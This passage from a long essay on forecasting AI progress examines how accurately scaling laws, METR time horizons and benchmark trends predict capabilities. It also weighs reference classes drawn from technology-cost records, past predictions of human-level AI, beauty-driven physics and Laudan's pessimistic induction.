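Zhao and Ren emphasise that a power law describes only the middle of a longer curve. With very little data, a model can do no better than guess, and with enough data the loss flattens near its floor. The theories predict this general shape, but forecasters can't yet use them to work out how much of the power-law stretch is left for today's largest models.

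## How accurately trends predict what AI systems can do

To forecast abilities, researchers have to predict performance on tasks from loss, computing power or dates. These forecasts have been less accurate than forecasts of loss, though the errors from the best-known trend have so far been mainly underestimates.

### Benchmark scores

Researchers test predictions of benchmark scores much as they test scaling laws, on models larger than those used to fit the trend. In one study, the average error was under 3 percentage points for models that used up to 6.7 times as much computing power as the fitted models. In another, forecasts were useful only within a factor of about 100 in computing power. Computing power usually grows fourfold to sixfold a year, so a factor of 6.7 is little more than a year of progress, and a factor of 100 is about three years.

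An average also hides the tasks that follow no simple curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie and two colleagues re-examined published results and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. On other tasks, scores jumped suddenly, showed no trend or got worse as the loss fell. Small changes to an experiment could turn one pattern into another.

Steady progress in an underlying skill can produce a sudden jump in a score. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about 1% of such tasks. At 90% per step it finishes 12%, at 95% it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. A forecaster who had seen only the scores of 1% and 12% would have trouble predicting the later scores.

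Scores also stop at 100%, so a benchmark can't show that one model is far more capable than another once both score 99%. Even at lower scores, nobody knows whether going from 60% to 70% takes as much new ability as going from 70% to 80%.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon has no such ceiling, because a task can always be longer. To calculate it, METR first determines how long each task takes people. The version introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which take from about a second to about 30 hours. For most of them, METR uses the geometric mean of the times professionals took when they succeeded, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. For the 29% of tasks without a usable time, METR relies on an expert's estimate.

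An AI system then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the chance of success is 50% whatever the value of β. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, METR's results imply an h of about 12 hours and a β of roughly 0.6. The formula then gives an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 40% chance on a 24-hour task. The 80% horizon is h/4^(1/β), or about 1.2 hours.

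METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Many tasks are similar, so METR gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n. Nine versions of one puzzle therefore count as three tasks. Finally, METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates. It doesn't use the dates to estimate h, so the method doesn't build in the exponential growth that appears on the plot.

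A system's chance of success can vary widely among tasks whose length matches its 50% horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### A year of the seven-month trend

In early 2025 METR measured a time horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, and reported that horizons had been doubling every seven months. Extending that trend by twelve months, or 1.7 doublings, gives about 3.2 hours for February 2026. METR then measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the low end was well above the prediction.

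The prediction depended heavily on which stretch of the past the forecaster extended:

| Assumed doubling time | Where it came from | Predicted horizon in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Models since 2019 | 3.2 hours |
| 4.5 months | The compromise in the "AI 2027" model | 6.2 hours |
| 3.5 months | Models since 2024 | 10.6 hours |

All three forecasts assume steady doubling. The one based on the fewest data points was the most accurate, though nobody could have known in advance that it would be. Anyone who had lowered the 3.2-hour figure further because of the failures in physics would have been less accurate than all three.

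Forecasts of faster progress had looked bad only six months earlier. In the LessWrong post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps reaching an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon less than a third as long. Progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

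METR also changed its task suite between the two measurements, from 170 tasks for the 59-minute figure to 228 for the 12-hour one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored almost the same on both suites, at 56 and 60 minutes in METR's comparison, so the change hardly affects the starting point. Stronger models' horizons rose more, GPT-5's by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. If the new suite had also inflated Opus 4.6's figure by 55%, the old suite would have given about 7.7 hours, still more than twice the prediction.

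Other choices matter as much. In a note from March 2026, METR reworked the estimate for Opus 4.6 in several ways:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Leave out tasks whose text is public | 7.2 hours |
| Fit a different reasonable curve | Down to about 7.8 hours |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | About 8.4 hours, very uncertain |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |

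Together, the three largest reductions would lower the 12-hour figure to about 3.3 hours, which is still on the old trend line. The case that progress was faster than the trend is therefore strong, but the 12-hour figure is rough.

The estimate is so rough because METR was running out of hard tasks. Cotra, who now works there, counted 19 software tasks of more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, which left few to show where its ability ended. People had completed only 5 of the suite's 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, so the lengths of the others were estimates. A few tasks could also change the result a lot. Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor on a few public tasks about optimising machine-learning code, and these account for most of the drop to 7.2 hours. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks.

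The fitted curve behaves oddly near the edge of the data. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, which keeps the predicted success rate above 50% for longer tasks. METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours on that suite are unreliable.

### The S-curve of February 2026

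Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, the University of Pennsylvania paper that Scott Alexander gave as an example of predicting a slowdown too early. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, so the S-curve typically missed by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18. The S-curve's turning point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025.

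The comparison favours the S-curve because it has three adjustable constants and the exponential has only two. The comparison also measures errors in minutes, while METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons and so tries to keep percentage errors small. Predicting 150 minutes for a model with a horizon of 170 adds 400 to the sum of squared errors, while predicting 10 minutes for a model with a horizon of 5 adds only 25, even though that prediction is twice the true value. A curve fitted to minimise squared errors in minutes will therefore follow the last few models closely, and the early ones will have little effect on it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the curves were fitted by minimising different quantities, and that they had too few models to hold any back for a test.

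New models soon provided that test. An S-curve of this kind turns at half its ceiling. METR's estimates around the turn were 94 minutes for a model from April 2025 and 109 minutes for one from July, so the ceiling must have been roughly 200 minutes. The paper's data ended with a November 2025 model at 173 minutes. METR had already estimated 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December, but the interval reached down to 110, below the ceiling. Opus 4.6 clearly exceeded the ceiling, since even the bottom of its interval was 318 minutes.

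Ge and colleagues presented the curve to "highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", not as a forecast to rely on, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. The curve's failure doesn't refute their point about fragility, but it does show that a close fit to the past can be very weak evidence about the future, even when the fit is twelve times better than the alternative's on the chosen measure.

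Ge and colleagues' other model treats a system's capability as a base model's ability multiplied by the improvement from extra training that teaches it to reason through a problem before answering. Each factor follows its own S-curve. They prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. On this account, METR's straight line continues only as long as researchers keep finding new methods before gains from the existing ones level off.

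They estimated that the base models had passed their turning point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. Horizons were still growing exponentially in November 2026. A defender of their model could reply that another breakthrough had arrived since, but would have to name it. Otherwise, any continuation of the trend could be taken as evidence of a new breakthrough, and no result could count against the model.

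### How far the choice of curve matters

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis from early 2026, makes the case for fragility more carefully. It fits four shapes of growth to the success and failure of each model on each task. By the usual statistical scores, all four describe the data about equally well, but they lead to different dates:

| Shape of growth | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
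|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Steady acceleration | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The dates are averages, and the ranges around them are wide. For a 125-year horizon, a threshold chosen with automated coding in mind, the 95% range under steady doubling runs from June 2031 to October 2033. Excluding the curve that levels off, the forecast dates differ by ten months for a one-month horizon and by more than two and a half years for a 125-year horizon. As with the rival formulas for training loss, curves that agree on the existing data diverge as they are extended further.

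Thomas Kwa, who helped develop the time horizon at METR, replied that the data go back to 2019 and that some of the curves would probably fit the earlier models badly. A new fit to all the data still showed little difference between the curves. No single smooth curve fit well, because the trend bends in 2024.

The reanalysis also claims that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of completing an easy one-hour task, 80% for an average one and 30% for a hard one. If the three kinds are equally common, its chance of completing a random one-hour task is only 68%. METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the reanalysis gives 0.8 minutes.

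A statistician who works with METR agreed with the definition, built a similar model, and still got considerably longer 80% horizons than METR's. The difference may come from how each model treats the tasks that nobody has timed. There is no such dispute about the 50% horizon, which is a good reason to prefer it for tracking the trend. The 80% horizon is closer to what an employer would want to know, which is how long a task can be before an AI system stops being fairly reliable.

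### What a doubling means

In October, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested whether every doubling on METR's logarithmic plot takes the same amount of new ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, they used results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task was for the systems, and compared this with how long the task took people.

For AI systems, task difficulty rose steadily with task length over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A curve that allowed for the flat stretch predicted held-back results better than a straight line did on all 12 measures.

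This changes the horizons of some older models a good deal, but Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They also plotted the systems' estimated ability without converting it into human time, and the rescaled plot was almost identical to METR's original. The flat stretch affects only a small part of the range, so it distorts the meaning of a particular horizon more than the trend.

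The bigger worry is that the suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so past data can't show whether difficulty levels off again or rises steeply beyond that point. Cotra gives a reason to expect it to level off. A team can usefully divide up a month-long project, unlike an hour of debugging, and many long projects may just be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, a system that reliably handled 80-hour tasks might manage much longer projects with little extra ability. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. The AI Futures Project's argument for a curve that bends upwards also assumes that very long tasks require mostly the same skills, and no one has yet tested this on such tasks.

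Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis in November to allow for failed attempts, small samples and guessed task lengths. These adjustments never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. Counting people's failed attempts raised individual horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

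If every task really takes 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, every horizon is also 2.3 times as long, so the trend line moves up without getting steeper. With a doubling time of four months, such an error would change the date when AI systems reach any given horizon by about five months. But if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take a typical professional, and the true growth would be faster. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

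The choice of tasks affects the slope more than the measurements of how long people take to do them. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old task suite and is 131 days on the new one. METR attributes the change to a slightly different mix of task difficulties, which it considers natural when a suite grows without rigid rules for selecting tasks. Over two years, the old rate multiplies the time horizon by about 21 and the new one by about 48. Both rates fall within the uncertainty of the estimates, so a two-year forecast from this trend could be off by a factor of two even if the trend continued perfectly.

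### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

In November 2026 METR replaced the exhausted task suite. Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. The seven-month doubling time of early 2025 amounts to a little more than threefold a year, so the trend had become steeper, though many people had expected it to flatten.

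Results were weaker on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, as its own researchers do, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

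Models are improving at tasks whose results are hard to verify, but nobody knows how fast. METR rated the test designs of the best models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar" and those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". Two ratings are too few to establish a trend, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends for such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

A plausible cause of the gap is that companies improve their models by reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer, as it can for most coding and mathematics. Rewarding a model for choosing a good research direction is much harder, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was right. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, and it warned that progress on other kinds of work might not have sped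 up in the same way.

Outside software, the time a task takes people may also be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite research by METR in which task length was a weak predictor of whether AI systems could answer questions about videos. Another study they cite found the same weakness across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Forecasters can still calculate a time horizon in those areas, but a longer horizon wouldn't reliably mean that a system could do the tasks shorter than it. METR did find exponential trends in several other fields, though the time horizons differed widely. The pace of improvement may therefore generalize across fields better than any particular time horizon.

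### Paid work

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that someone had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic published scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

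In thirteen months, the best agents went from failing nearly every project to matching a professional on two in five. This is strong evidence against the idea that AI systems are improving only on artificial tests, but it doesn't show that time horizons predict paid work. No formula connects a horizon with a score on the index, and METR's trend would have been compatible with a score of 10% or 70%. Extending the index's own growth doesn't work either, because the score rose by a factor of 16.5, and another rise of that size would take it to about 680%. An S-curve would keep the score from exceeding 100%, but two points can't determine its shape, especially when leading models released within a few months of each other differ by a factor of two.

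AI systems do less well in tests inside organisations. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports how six models did on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group that ran the test. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of its general capabilities index. A freelancer's brief has to include most of what matters, whereas an employee already knows what colleagues want and what they have tried. METR says its time horizons are closer to what a new hire could do without that knowledge. METR also found that scores dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of having a program check it.

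A test with a fixed standard can also miss progress. If the models had met half of Epoch AI's requirements a year ago and nine tenths now, the result would be the same both times. Hong's result is therefore evidence of how good the models are today, but little evidence of how fast they are improving.

Some AI companies have started to measure time horizons on their own staff's work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared these figures with horizons estimated from benchmarks for the same models. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because the benchmark figures are extrapolated from another index rather than measured by METR, and analysts disagree most about 80% horizons.

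The effect of such a gap on forecasts depends on whether it is growing. If it stayed at a factor of 33, real work would be about five doublings behind the benchmarks. At 3.6 months per doubling, a forecaster could correct for this by adding 18 months to every date. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. If that continues, a forecaster who extends METR's line to office work will predict dates that are too early by a growing margin, even if the line stays accurate for the benchmarks.

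## When a record in one field bears on forecasts in another

A forecaster who extends METR's trend to office work has few results from offices to use as evidence, and a forecaster of general intelligence has no direct results. Both have to use results from other cases, and their conclusions depend on which cases they choose.

Suppose half of all 60-year-old smokers live to 80, and four in five 60-year-old marathon runners do. A 60-year-old who smokes and runs marathons belongs to both groups, so neither figure is obviously the right estimate of their chance of reaching 80. Smokers who run marathons would be a better group, but a doctor may know only a handful of them. Each further detail makes the group smaller, until it contains only the person in question and there is no record to forecast from.

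This is the reference class problem. Philosophers usually treat it as a difficulty for accounts that define probability as a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that other accounts have their own versions of it, including the one that defines probability as a personal degree of belief. A forecaster therefore can't avoid the problem by calling a probability a personal opinion.

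The problem is less serious for someone who makes many predictions at once. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can then reduce it efficiently, although they can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can find out which details improve its predictions, and a developer predicting the losses of a hundred models can do much the same. But the arrival of general intelligence is an individual case, so these tools can't solve the problem for forecasts of it.

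### Four places to look for a record

| Reference class | What it shares with an AI forecast | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty-driven physics | Experts who trust simplicity | Frequent measurements of the thing predicted |
| Technology costs | A measured quantity that improves roughly exponentially | Anything like a threshold for general intelligence |
| Past predictions of human-level AI | The same event | A measured trend, in most cases |
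| Earlier extrapolations of AI trends | The same measures and similar systems | Many independent cases |

### Technology costs

The largest record of trend forecasts is for technology costs. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected data on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, and tested six rules for predicting their costs. They fitted each rule to the data up to a past date, then compared its predictions with the actual costs after that date.

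One rule was a general form of Moore's law, in which a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936 and in which cost falls by the same percentage each time total production doubles. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined the two showed a typical result of overfitting. It fitted the past well but predicted so badly that the researchers dropped it.

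The errors were larger for forecasts further into the future. When Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar panels, they expected to be off by a factor of about 2 for 2020 and about 5 for 2030. They also found that errors varied much more between technologies than between forecasting rules. For someone applying these results to AI, deciding which technologies resemble AI therefore matters more than deciding which curve to fit.

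Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast such errors should grow. In their model, the logarithm of a cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock, and the shocks add up. If a forecaster estimates the steady amount from the last *m* yearly changes and predicts the cost τ years ahead, the average squared error should be

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

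in units of the squared size of a typical shock. The τ inside the brackets comes from shocks that have yet to happen, and τ²/m comes from misjudging the trend. Suppose a typical shock is 10%. After ten years, a forecast based on five yearly changes should be off by a factor of about 2.2, and one based on sixteen by a factor of about 1.5.

They tested this on more than 6,000 forecasts, made up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew much as the formula predicts as the forecasts reached further ahead, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. After correcting for this, they forecast the price of solar modules. The price was $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been falling by about 10% a year. At that rate it would reach about $0.15 in 2030. They gave a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. AI forecasts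 rarely come with a range that someone has checked against thousands of earlier errors.

Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. METR's time horizon, with a doubling time of seven months, has grown faster than any technology in the data improved. If the relationship still held at that speed, a typical yearly shock would multiply or divide the time horizon by about 2.5. METR's measurement of 12 hours in February 2026, when the old trend implied 3.2 hours, would then not be unusual, and a forecaster should have expected misses of that size in either direction.

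This record makes forecasting look easier than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. That was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but in 1960 nobody could have known which group nuclear power would end up in. For several decades, experts underestimated its cost in the United States by a factor of about three. Even the technologies that did improve progressed slightly more slowly than forecasts made more than 11 years ahead had predicted, though few of the data series were that long.

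Costs are also easier to compare over time than abilities. Nagy and colleagues used only technologies whose unit had stayed the same, such as a kilowatt-hour of electricity, and nobody has an equivalent unit of intelligence. Solar panels don't become a different kind of thing when they reach a certain price. The cost record is therefore a good guide to how far a measured AI trend may deviate, but it is of little use for predicting what happens when the trend reaches a given level.

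### Past predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some made as early as the 1950s. The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. About a third put the event 16 to 25 years away. The most quoted finding was that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts.

That finding was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec each appeared among both the experts and the non-experts. Sotala (2016) acknowledged the error in a post with the same title and noted that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

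When Armstrong sorted the predictions by profession, 54% of those from researchers working on general intelligence fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers and 13% of those from people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The preference for dates about two decades away partly remained after the correction, but we can't tell from the data which group was more accurate.

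By 2012, 15 of the 95 predictions had failed and none had come true. None could have, because predictions of human-level AI can only fail or remain untested until it arrives. Similarly, someone at a bus stop who says every minute that the bus will come within the next minute will be wrong every time until it comes, however likely it was to come soon. The failures show that some people were too confident about early dates, but we can't infer from them how likely the next prediction is to be wrong.

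The sample is also biased. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers assembled the database, notes that people who thought AI was imminent were probably more likely to publish a prediction than people who expected it in 200 years.

The survey is more useful for its account of why such predictions go wrong. Armstrong and Sotala drew on research into when experts perform well, and found that this depends heavily on quick feedback. People who predict the date of human-level AI usually get none. They also distinguished progress that comes from "grind", meaning steady work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. We can often estimate how long grind will take. As an example of a problem that needs insight, they asked how anyone could estimate the time needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. A forecaster who extends a trend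 in computing power to general intelligence assumes that only grind remains, and has to defend that assumption.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) followed this with case studies of five predictions, including those of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field. Armstrong's summary lists several lessons, including that experts are generally overconfident and that models outperform expert judgement. Many of the 95 predictions were just opinions, so they are more like Sutskever's estimate of 5 to 20 years than a forecast of next year's time horizon.

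Earlier extrapolations of AI trends are the closest match for that forecast. They have been accurate for training loss, and their errors for time horizons have mostly been underestimates. But nearly all of this record comes from a few years of rapidly growing investment, so it is little evidence of how the trends behave when spending stops growing.

### How to weigh an unconfirmed prediction

Before using physics as a reference class, we have to decide how to treat unconfirmed predictions. In the earlier example, the woman who has lost her keys is 50% sure they are in the kitchen, and if they are there, her search has an 80% chance of finding them.

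Out of 100 mornings like this, the keys are in the kitchen on 50, and she finds them on 40 of those. On the other 60 mornings she finds nothing, though the keys are in the kitchen on 10 of them. So after an unsuccessful search, the chance that they are there is 10 in 60, or about 17%. If she only glances at the house from across the street, she couldn't have seen the keys even if they were there, so the chance stays at 50%.

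In general, if the prior probability is *p* and the experiment would detect the effect with probability *d*, a null result leaves a probability of

p(1 − d)/(1 − pd)

assuming that the experiment never produces a false alarm. Starting from 50%, this gives:

| Chance that the experiment would detect the effect | Probability after a null result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 17% |
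| 95% | 5% |

The Large Hadron Collider would almost certainly have found gluinos of 1 TeV that decayed in the usual ways. Since it didn't, they very probably don't exist. The searches for colliding bubble universes had an unknown and possibly tiny chance of success, so their failure hardly counts against other universes. Recording both as failures treats the bubble searches as if they were as thorough as the gluino search. Recording untested theories as successes would be just as wrong, since they keep whatever probability they had before.

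### How much should the physics record count?

We can now combine two records. Let *w* be the weight of a physics case compared with an AI case. If *w* is 1, they count equally. If *w* is 0.1, ten physics cases count as much as one AI case. If we start by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, the chance that the next AI forecast succeeds is

(1 + AI successes + w × physics successes) / (2 + AI cases + w × physics cases)

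For illustration, suppose that 1 in 10 beauty-driven theories succeeded and that 8 in 10 AI trend forecasts did. Compare a forecast of the kind that has this AI record with a forecast of a new kind that has no record at all:

| Weight on physics | With 8 successes in 10 AI tests | With no AI tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 70% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 21% |
| 1 | 45% | 17% |

At a weight of 0.1, the physics record lowers the expected success rate by 5 percentage points for the tested forecast and 13 for the untested one. At a weight of 0.5, it lowers them by 19 and 29 points, so ten tests only partly offset the physics record if it is weighted heavily. With 80 successes in 100 tests, a weight of 0.5 would lower the expected success rate by only 3 points, from 79% to 76%. The physics record comes to matter little as a forecast's own tests accumulate. Forecasts of training loss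 are close to this well-tested case, while forecasts of general intelligence belong in the right-hand column, with the untested forecast.

The figure of 1 in 10 is much lower than the success rate in the list of predictions in the section on the multiverse. Of the settled predictions there since 1960, five were confirmed and two refuted. At a weight of 0.5, that record would raise an untested forecast from 50% to 64%. Counting only the predictions since 1975, and treating untested ones as failures, would instead lower it to 38%. Whether physics counts against an AI forecast can therefore depend on which physics cases are included.

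To show that beauty misled physicists, a critic also needs the failure rate of theories that lacked it, and textbooks record those failures even less reliably than the elegant ones. If 1 in 10 beautiful theories succeeded but only 1 in 50 ugly ones did, beauty would still be a useful guide, because a physicist who preferred beautiful theories would be right five times as often. The low success rate would then show that most new fundamental theories fail, which has little bearing on a forecast of next year's time horizon.

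### What should set the weight

How much the record of beauty-driven physics counts against AI forecasts should depend on whether the same causes of error operate in both fields, not on whether people in both talk about elegance. Similarly, if a kitchen scale reads ten grams too high, we have a reason to distrust other scales from the same factory, but not every scale of the same colour.

Branahl thinks a central reason theorists working beyond the standard model relied on simplicity is that they had no measurements to choose between their theories. Branahl adds that particle physics is especially prone to this mistake because it aims to find a few simple principles behind a complicated world. Researchers who study complicated things for their own sake use aesthetic criteria much less. Forecasters of training loss have plenty of data and don't need loss to be fundamentally simple. Someone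 who argues that intelligence must rest on a single principle has an aim much closer to a particle physicist's, and usually has less data.

Another cause was that physicists could adjust a theory after a bad result. A team that publishes a predicted loss before training has almost no such freedom, but a forecaster who chooses how long a time horizon counts as automated research has a lot. So the physics record should carry close to zero weight against a forecast of the next model's loss, and perhaps substantial weight against a forecast date that depends on a threshold nobody has tested.

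Researchers can check whether it makes sense to pool forecast errors across technologies when predicting costs. Farmer and Lafond assumed that all 53 technologies follow the same kind of random process, each with its own rate of change and size of shock. After adjusting the errors for these differences, they found that a single distribution described them well. This justifies using errors in forecasts of DRAM chip prices to judge a forecast for solar modules. Nobody has done the same for beauty-driven theories and AI trends, so any weight given to the physics record in an AI forecast is a judgement. An honest forecaster would give the result for several weights, and these results would differ a lot for an untested forecast.

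### When ten forecasts are worth fewer than ten

The calculation treats each AI success as a separate piece of evidence, but AI forecasts overlap. A forecast from January 2025 to January 2026 and one from March 2025 to March 2026 cover ten of the same months, and one unexpected improvement could make both wrong. Farmer and Lafond had the same problem with thousands of overlapping forecasts, so they simulated many artificial data sets with the same overlaps to see how much the results would vary by chance.

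When two forecasting methods tend to make the same errors, their agreement adds little to the evidence from either one. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Moore's law and Wright's law nearly always err in the same direction and by a similar amount. Sarma and colleagues report that between two surveys a year apart, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power also moved earlier, which Sarma and colleagues think strengthens the signal. The agreement strengthens it only modestly, because the researchers, traders and modellers were all reacting to the same new AI systems.

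If ten overlapping AI tests contain only as much information as two and a half separate ones, the expected success rate at a weight of 0.5 on physics falls from 56% to 37%. This is the best argument for letting the physics record count for more.

But the physics cases overlap too, so a critic who discounts overlapping successes in AI has to discount the physics failures as well. Many of the failed versions of supersymmetry relied on the same argument from naturalness, so their failures are closer to one mistake than to ten. If the physics cases are also cut to a quarter of their number, the expected rate at a weight of 0.5 goes back up to 54%.

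### Choosing a convenient class

People tend to choose the reference class that supports what they already think. An optimist compares AI with transistors, while a sceptic compares it with supersymmetry or Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction. Armstrong and Sotala describe how Kurzweil put biological evolution, technology and computing into a single class of accelerating processes. A class that broad can include almost anything, and its members have few causes in common.

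Forecasters can limit this by naming the class and the rule for membership before they look at the outcomes. They can also ask whether they would accept the class if it supported the opposite conclusion. A sceptic who cites supersymmetry because physicists found it elegant should also count the positron. An optimist who cites solar panels should also count nuclear power. These precautions don't identify the correct class, but they make it harder to reach a desired result by leaving out awkward cases.

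Armstrong and Sotala suggest another check for trends whose causes nobody fully understands, which is to ask whether the trend would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. They judge that Moore's law mainly needed a market economy and no major catastrophes. Recent AI trends seem to depend also on a few companies' willingness to keep multiplying their spending. That is a reason to give the smooth history of computer chips less than full weight when forecasting AI.

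### Laudan's argument from past false theories

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about a similar inference from past failures. Scientific realists hold that a theory that explains and predicts well is probably at least close to the truth. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, answered with a list of once-successful theories that relied on things that don't exist, such as phlogiston (a substance supposedly released by burning), caloric (a fluid supposed to carry heat) and the ether (a supposed medium for light waves). He guessed that for every successful theory whose objects we still believe in, one could find "half a dozen" whose objects we don't. Many readers took this as an argument that today's theories will probably turn out to be false too.

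Laudan's argument goes further than the complaint about supersymmetry, because the theories Laudan cites had passed tests, whereas superpartners never appeared. Even so, it need not undermine AI trends with a good record. Laudan attacked the claim that successful theories are true, but did not deny that false ones, such as his example of Newtonian mechanics, can predict well. A forecaster who extends a scaling law needs it to predict the next loss, which it can do even if every current explanation of it is wrong.

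Critics have questioned Laudan's count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* asks where the six-to-one ratio comes from and how to decide what counts as one theory. The same questions apply to success rates for beauty-driven physics.

Others object that the argument ignores the evidence for current theories. Park (2011) argues in *A Confutation of the Pessimistic Induction* that current theories are more successful than past ones, so the past failures don't carry over to them. If past failures always outweighed new evidence, scientists would have no reason to do experiments. In the calculation above, the physics record would then determine an AI forecast's success rate, however many tests the forecast passed. Defenders of Laudan can reply that scientists in every period thought their own evidence was better, so Park has to show that the difference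 is large enough to matter.

Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, find that both sides of the debate mistakenly ignore the base rate, which is how common true theories were before anyone tested them. Suppose scientists propose 100 true theories and 6,000 false ones, and all the true theories and a tenth of the false ones are successful. Then 600 false theories and 100 true ones are successful, which is exactly Laudan's ratio of six to one. Yet success raises the chance that a theory is true from under 2% to 14%. A long list of successful but false theories may only show that scientists propose many false theories.

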